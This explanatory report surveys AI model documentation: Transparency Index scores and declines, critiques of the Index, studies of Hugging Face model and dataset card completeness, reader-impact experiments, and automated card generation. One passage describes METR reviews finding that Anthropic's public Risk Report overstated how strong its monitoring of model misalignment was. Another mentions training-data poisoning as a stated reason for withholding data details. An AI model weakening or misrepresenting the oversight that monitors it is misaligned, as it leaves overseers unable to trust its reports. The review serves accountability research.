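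| OpenAI | o3 | 48 | 49 | 35 | company |
| DeepSeek | R1 (open weights) | – | – | 32 | Index team |
| Meta | Llama 4 (open weights) | 54 | 60 | 31 | company |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3 (open weights) | – | – | 26 | Index team |
| Mistral | Medium 3 | – | 55 | 18 | Index team |
| Midjourney | V7 | – | – | 14 | Index team |
| xAI | Grok 3 | – | – | 14 | Index team |

Companies disclosed least about the properties of their training data, such as its size and mix of languages. They earned 15% of the available points there on average, and eight of the 13 earned none. The next lowest scores were for usage data (25%) and computing power (26%). Companies disclosed much more about their rules for acceptable use (69%) and the safeguards they offer to downstream developers (75%).

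Twelve companies published tests of what their models can do, but only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested for risks before release and published the results at the same time. Wan and colleagues think more companies publish capability results because good ones help sell a model, whereas someone could use published risks to sue the company.

IBM earned every upstream point, so full disclosure about data and computing power is possible for a commercial developer. But IBM put the total cost of its Granite 3 8B model at $10 million, and Writer, the only other company to give a figure, spent $7–8 million. The developers whose models probably took the most computing power to train disclose the least about it. IBM's example is weak evidence of what OpenAI or Google would lose by publishing the same facts, since they may have more secrets that rivals would want.

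The four companies that sell mainly to businesses (IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs and Amazon) averaged 68, and the other nine averaged about 29. Part of that gap comes from how the team collected the information, because all four wrote their own reports, and companies that did so averaged 54, compared with 25 for the rest. But Google, Meta and OpenAI also wrote their own and averaged only 36, so the difference between the two groups does seem real. Amazon's score of 39 is a reason not to overstate it.

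### Did transparency fall in 2025?

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's website, lists "Companies score worse this year" as its first finding and reports that the mean score fell by 17 points. The two editions differ too much for their means to be compared directly.

Of the 100 indicators in 2025, 55 were new and 9 were unchanged. The team adapted the other 36 from old ones, often making them stricter. Five companies that averaged about 63 in 2024 dropped out of the Index, and the four newcomers averaged 21.5. The nine companies with scores in both years fell from an average of 55 to 49, so about two-thirds of the headline drop disappears when only these companies are compared.

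The share of contacted companies that agreed to write reports also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. In a report, a company can disclose unpublished facts that no outside search could find. Anthropic and Mistral wrote reports in 2024 but not in 2025. The average score of the other seven companies fell by only 2 points, from 56 to 54.

Some companies' scores changed far more than that small average. IBM gained 31 points and Writer 16, while Meta lost 29 and OpenAI 14. Seven of the nine companies scored lower than in 2024. Stricter indicators probably explain some of the smaller losses, but IBM and Meta were scored on the same indicators and went from within four points of each other the year before to 64 points apart.

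Some companies also stopped disclosing facts that they had disclosed about earlier models. This is the best evidence that transparency declined, because it doesn't depend on how anyone counts points. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its supplier of computing power in 2024 but named no supplier in 2025. AI21 Labs had given the size of its training data (1.2 trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models process), the computing power it used and a range for the energy. It gave none of these for its 2025 flagship model, and its answer on environmental impact referred to its suppliers' sustainability programmes. Meta described the risks it considered for Llama 2 in a technical report but released no such report for Llama 4.

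Mistral's 37-point fall is harder to interpret. Its 2024 flagship had open weights and its 2025 flagship did not, so the two scores are for quite different products. Users of Mistral's best model had less information than before, but Mistral may not have become more secretive about any particular model.

In 2024, companies wrote their own reports for the first time and used them to publish new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. Much of that year's rise in scores came from these disclosures. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2025) concluded in *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* that the Index had probably contributed to the improvement. If so, a company's score depends partly on how much time its staff will give to the Index, and in 2025 they gave less.

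### Why companies say they stay silent

Anthropic said that the information for 27 indicators is proprietary and that it withholds it to protect "competitive advantages and intellectual property". It gave more specific reasons for a few others, saying that an organisation chart could put employees who work on sensitive parts of the model at risk. It also said that some safety tests contain dangerous information, and that a published test might end up in a later model's training data and become worthless. It added that naming the sources of licensed data would not necessarily make development more responsible.

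Google's reasons vary more by topic. It argued that details about training data could help someone poison that data by planting harmful material for the model to learn from, and that figures on computing power, combined with other facts, could help competitors work out its methods. It also pointed out that the industry has no standard way to report environmental impact. Amazon acknowledged that it does not disclose the information for 33 indicators.

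The 2025 edition leaves out nine other companies that the team contacted. Seven, including Microsoft, Apple and Nvidia, declined to take part, and two, Zhipu AI and Stability AI, did not reply. One company said it was not an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy. A third thought this kind of transparency was inappropriate for companies that sell to businesses, although the three highest scorers all sell to businesses.

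Anthropic's argument for keeping test questions secret is strong, and it also applies to outside testers. Security is a weaker reason for withholding information in general. Google and Anthropic both disclose how they protect their models' weights from theft, and the Index team thinks companies can do this in the detail it requires with little or no loss of security. Trade secrecy is the hardest reason to assess from outside, since only the company knows what a rival would learn. Wan and colleagues also point to the copyright lawsuits against developers as a motive, which Google's list doesn't include.

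### The 2023 critique

Nathan Lambert, SE Gyges, Stella Biderman and Aviya Skowron published a critique soon after the first edition. They argued that the Index mostly measured how well a company documents a commercial product. Many points went to items such as usage policies and feedback channels, which a company running a chatbot needs anyway but a research group releasing a model may not. They also thought the Index encouraged companies to collect easy points while withholding what researchers most wanted to know.

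Their main example was BLOOM-Z, a language model from BigScience, a large research collaboration coordinated by the company Hugging Face. Its creators had publicly documented its data and training. The critics said the Index team had scored it wrongly and the method gave too little credit for open weights and open data. BLOOM-Z scored 53, one point behind the top-ranked model, Meta's Llama 2, even though Meta had not disclosed what data Llama 2 was trained on.

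The Index team distinguishes openness, which it defines as public access to at least a model's weights, from transparency, which it defines as public access to information. Someone with the weights can run the model privately, study it and modify it without asking permission, but can't learn from the weights who labelled the data, how many people use the model or what the developer does about abuse.

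The 2025 scores support the distinction. Writer scored 72 without releasing its weights, while DeepSeek, which does release them, scored 32 and got no points for usage data, impact or monitoring after release. The five companies with open flagship models averaged 50, compared with 35 for the other eight, but without IBM the open group's average is 39. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found a similar gap in August 2026. None of 16 notable open releases came with the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI requires.

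Still, the distinction doesn't fully answer the critics. Open weights let outsiders discover things the developer never wrote down, including faults it doesn't know about. The 2025 edition gives open weights one point, the same as an organisation chart, although a researcher testing a model for bias may find the weights more useful than a dozen policies.

Wan and colleagues largely accept the criticism that the index rewarded box-ticking. They acknowledge that earlier editions gave points for disclosures that were not useful, so they tightened indicators like the one on capabilities. A developer that calls its tests reproducible must now release the code and prompts. The new indicators on training data are more specific, and one uses criteria from the Open Source Initiative's definition. Lambert was among the outside reviewers of the new list.

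Box-ticking is still possible, however. For the first time, the team gave companies a sample answer to each indicator, and almost all of IBM's answers follow the format of the samples. The samples make reports easier to compare, but they also make it easier to write an answer that earns the point. The index also still focuses on commercial products. The 2025 edition has 36 downstream indicators, one more than before, and the team added questions about companies as organisations, such as whether they protect whistleblowers. It excludes non-profit and academic developers because their practices differ from those of companies.

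Companies that write their own reports can now help prevent scoring errors like the one the critics alleged by making sure the team sees the relevant facts. The team still had to search for information on the other six companies. The AI agent found 13 extra items per company, which suggests that people searching alone, as they did in 2023, could easily have missed things.

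## How fully the documents are completed, and what readers do with them

The 13 companies in the latest edition of the Index supply only a small share of the world's AI models. University groups, start-ups and hobbyists publish theirs on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. By October 2022, more than 20,000 accounts had uploaded at least one model there. Each model's page displays the developer's README file under the label "Model card". Hugging Face suggests what to write but doesn't check the result, so a model card may be a full report or a single line.

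Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) found in *What's documented in AI?* that 32,111 (43%) of the 74,970 models on Hugging Face on 1 October 2022 had a model card. Those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. The researchers then used software to search each card for words typical of each section, such as "CO2" for environmental impact.

| Section | All 32,111 cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
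|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Most developers described how they had trained a model, but few described how well it worked or where it failed. Liang and colleagues found test results in only 26.9% of the evaluation sections, and those results were mostly averages over a whole test set, with no breakdown by group. Two tools that train models automatically, rather than developers, generated 542 of the 639 environmental sections.

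Dataset cards, Hugging Face's version of datasheets, varied even more. *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (Yang, Liang and Zou, 2024) looked at 24,065 datasets in March 2023 and found 7,433 cards with text and 6,578 empty ones. Hugging Face recommends five sections, and 86.0% of the cards for the 100 most downloaded datasets had all five, compared with 7.9% of the cards for datasets with no downloads. Good documentation may attract users, but well-staffed teams probably also produce better datasets and better cards. Even among the top 100, the section on social impact, bias and limitations made up only 2.1% of the text.

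### More recent counts

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most downloaded open-weight models on 11 January 2026 and found cards for 498. The researchers searched the cards for safety terms from a list by NIST, the US standards institute, and found safety-specific content for 376 models (75.2%). Cards for 288 models mentioned information security, and cards for 183 mentioned harmful bias.

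That 75.2% is not comparable with the 39% of top cards that had a limitations section in 2022, because a single keyword can be enough to count toward the 75.2%. Chae and colleagues complain that many developers write only that a model "may generate harmful content", without describing any test or observed failure.

Among the 500 models studied, downloads did not predict how many safety terms a model's card contained, which seems to contradict earlier studies. The likely reason is that all 500 were popular, whereas those studies compared popular models with everything else on the site, including abandoned experiments. The developer mattered more than downloads in this group. Cards from Meta and Google contained many safety terms, while cards for Alibaba's Qwen models contained few.

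Keyword searches for standard headings can also miss sections with other names, so the 2022 and 2023 completion rates may be somewhat too low. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) found 947 different section names in 100 Hugging Face cards, 97 of them for usage information alone. Mamirov and colleagues graded each topic as detailed, merely mentioned or absent. Over 90% of the cards covered the model's architecture and evaluation metrics. About 65% covered safety evaluation and 60% covered bias, often superficially.

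Two smaller studies had similar results. *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, 2025) compared ten cards with 26 sets of AI ethics guidelines and found that developers concentrated on capabilities and reliability and neglected fairness, explainability and user autonomy. *Learning From the Best* (2026) examined what popular Hugging Face models have in common. Of the 18 cards it sampled, 17 included example code and 12 discussed intended uses, limitations, risks or misuse.

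Some information missing from a card is available elsewhere. *ES-Trace* (Xu, Wang and Tan, 2026) assessed 26 models that write code on 20 ethical topics, including consent for data use, workers' pay and energy consumption. A language model answered five yes-or-no questions about each topic in each document, and the researchers compared a sample of its answers with human judgments. The average score was 1.77 out of 5 for the cards alone and 2.82 when the papers and other documents they referred to were included. None of the 26 cards used Hugging Face's field for carbon emissions, although some of the technical papers gave figures.

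The choice of documents also changed the apparent trend. Xu and colleagues counted 14 large declines in disclosure and 7 large improvements between successive releases when they used only the cards, but 7 large declines and 16 large improvements when they included the linked documents. Users who read only the card miss this additional information. The links added little about wages and working conditions, because no document had evidence on these for most of the models.

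### Late and missing cards from large companies

Large companies write much longer documents, but they don't always publish them when the model comes out. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and its model card about three weeks later, saying that the first release was experimental. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying that it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published a model card in late August. Anyone who chose one of these models in its first weeks did so without a model card or system card. Companies also have a good deal of freedom because they decide for themselves which releases count as "experimental" or "frontier".

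Completeness scores don't capture such delays, and they depend heavily on the list of topics. Mamirov and colleagues also had three language models vote on the documentation of 50 models, and xAI scored around 80%, among the best of the companies. The Index gave xAI 14 out of 100, for an earlier model. Mamirov's scheme gives 45% of the weight to safety tests and critical risks, while the Index spreads its points over many more topics.

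### Whether completed documents are accurate

A developer can fill in every section with wrong or misleading claims. The studies above mostly recorded whether information was present, since outsiders seldom have anything to check it against. METR, the research group that contributed to the card for Claude Mythos 5.2, has had a rare chance to check the information a developer discloses. Anthropic published its *Risk Report* (2026) in August as a redacted version of an internal document, which METR was able to read.

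Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) concluded in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They based this on examples withheld from the public version of the report. That version could have given a stronger impression without containing a false sentence, because Anthropic had left out material that made an informed reader less confident. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and the reviewers made only minor changes after its comments. However, they worked only from the internal report, so they were comparing two versions of the company's own account and could not check either against its records.

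METR had much more access for a second review, on how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. According to the consultant Markus Brinsa in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the public version of Anthropic's report said that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2", while the private version put the central estimate just below 2 and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. If his account is right, the public version matched the company's best estimate but left out how uncertain that estimate was.

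The public still can't judge most of this evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, with the stated aim of protecting information that could speed up other AI developers. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions, say that redactions had affected its evidence, and list what it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what they are missing, which they wouldn't know from an ordinary system card. These reviews cover one report by one company that agreed to them, so they can't show how often other companies' public documents differ from their private ones.

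### What readers do with the documents

In the largest experiment on the effect of model cards, Liang and colleagues measured whether adding new cards changed downloads. One of them, a Hugging Face employee, wrote cards for 42 popular models that had no card or one of at most 100 words. The new cards averaged about 600 words and took 40 minutes each to write. The researchers compared weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after, and did the same for 92 similar models that got no new card. Subtracting the second group's change from the first's removes the effect of anything that influenced all the models alike.

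The employee uploaded the cards in two batches, a week apart. In the batch of 16 models, downloads rose by 29.0% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), and the comparison group showed no significant change. In the batch of 26, downloads rose by 2.2%, against 2.4% for the comparison group, so the cards had no visible effect.

Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the larger batch. This is not very convincing, because Thanksgiving fell in the three weeks after both uploads and would also have affected the comparison models. With only 16 models, a few unusual ones could also have produced much of the 29%. The experiment is weak evidence that cards increase downloads.

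Even a clear increase in downloads wouldn't show that anyone had understood a card. Companies' software downloads models automatically, often many times. A card with working example code can attract people who never read about the model's limits. And a good warning should persuade some readers to choose a different model, which would reduce downloads and make the card look less effective in this experiment.

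In a 2021 study, *Datasheets for Datasets Help ML Engineers Notice and Understand Ethical Issues in Training Data*, Karen Boyd gave 23 engineers a dataset with deliberate ethical problems and asked them to think aloud while using it to build a model. The eleven who also received a datasheet consulted it, and they mentioned ethical problems earlier and more often than the others. This is the best evidence that a datasheet can change what a reader notices, although these engineers didn't have to find the datasheet themselves. In *Datasheets Aren't Enough* (2025), Winata, Anugraha and colleagues claim that dataset users rarely use datasheets, but they give no figures.

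Anamaria Crisan and colleagues studied less expert readers in *Interactive Model Cards* (2022). An interactive card lets readers both read about a model and try it on their own examples. The researchers interviewed specialists about the idea, then watched 20 analysts who used such models at work but had no formal training in them. They concluded that interaction and careful design, including plain language and visible warnings, helped these analysts become familiar with a model. They collected reactions to the cards but didn't test whether the analysts made better decisions afterwards.

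A more recent experiment, *RiskRAG* (2025), directly examined how people choose a model. Participants read descriptions of two models and an intended use, picked one model and explained why. They then read a report on the models' risks and could change their choice. The researchers recorded how long people took and how confident they felt, and three researchers scored the explanations. The participants included designers and media professionals as well as developers, and the reports led them to choose more carefully. But the researchers' own software had compiled the reports, and people in an earlier trial had preferred them to the risk sections of existing cards. Readers may therefore get much less from the cards developers actually publish.

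There is almost no evidence on end users. The closest study, *Impact Assessment Card* (2025), compared a short card with a longer report about the risks and benefits of particular uses of AI. Its 235 respondents included 105 ordinary individuals. Participants found the card quicker to understand, though some thought it too simple for complex decisions. Developers gave the card 67 out of 100 on a standard usability scale and the report 59. Neither document was a model card, and usability scores don't measure whether readers act on what they read. There seems to be no published experiment on whether ordinary people would open a model card or system card, or whether one would change how they use a chatbot.

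### Prompting developers and generating cards automatically

A reminder might help developers who leave sections out because they forget them or don't know what to write. In *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*, Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2023) began by scoring 132 documents on 22 yes-or-no questions. Only 35% of the documents discussed ethics or bias, and fewer than 10% described how the developer had dealt with a problem. On bias, one company's card mentioned only that the company had tried to avoid it by leaving demographic data out of the model. Leaving out that data isn't enough, because other data can stand in for race or sex, as a postcode often does.

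The researchers then built DocML, an add-on for the notebooks in which data scientists write and run their code. It displays the sections of a model card beside the code, explains what belongs in each, links to good examples and warns about empty sections before export. They ran a test with 16 people, half of whom used DocML. Everyone received an incomplete model card and had about 40 minutes to improve it and to document a new model. The researchers had planted three contradictions between the card and the code without telling the participants.

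Three of the eight people with DocML added something about ethics, such as the model's use of race and ethnicity, and none of the eight without it did. Each person also had three planted errors to fix, and nobody found all three. The tool did not help with these, as the group with DocML fixed 9 of its 24 errors and the other group fixed 10. With so few people, the difference in ethics content could be partly luck, but the trial suggests that prompts can make a card more complete without making it more accurate. Bhat and colleagues could not test whether authors would keep responding to the prompts after months of use.

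Language models can now write entire model cards. In *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026) used one to write cards for 48 models, drawing on the models' papers, configuration files and similar material. Of these cards, 26 (54%) were entirely correct, and the other 22 typically had one inaccurate section. Most errors were speculation or citations of sources that didn't support the text. Sections that call for judgment, such as caveats and recommendations, differed most from those in human-written cards.

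These 48 models were easy cases, because Toma and colleagues picked them from among the most popular on Hugging Face and required each to have a card of at least 1,000 words. The quality of a generated card depended most on the model's associated paper, and many models that lack a card also lack a paper. The same researchers also built a tool that only rearranges an existing card under standard headings. It lost a median of 4.5% of the items of information and misplaced content in 1.9% of the sections. This tool may be more useful than the generator for comparing two models, since it replaces the 97 names for "usage" with a standard heading and has less opportunity to invent facts.

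In *MetaGAI*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested generated cards on a much larger scale, with 2,541 models and datasets. They found a trade-off between completeness and faithfulness to the source, so a tool that fills in more of the card is not necessarily better. When another language model checked draft cards against the original documents and edited them, one human rater's average score rose from 3.7 to about 4.4 out of 5, and another's from 3.0 to about 3.7.

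Ethical considerations was among the sections where the language models drafting the cards agreed most closely. Zhang and colleagues attribute this mainly to a lack of evidence, since the developers had written so little on the subject that there was almost nothing on which the drafts could differ.
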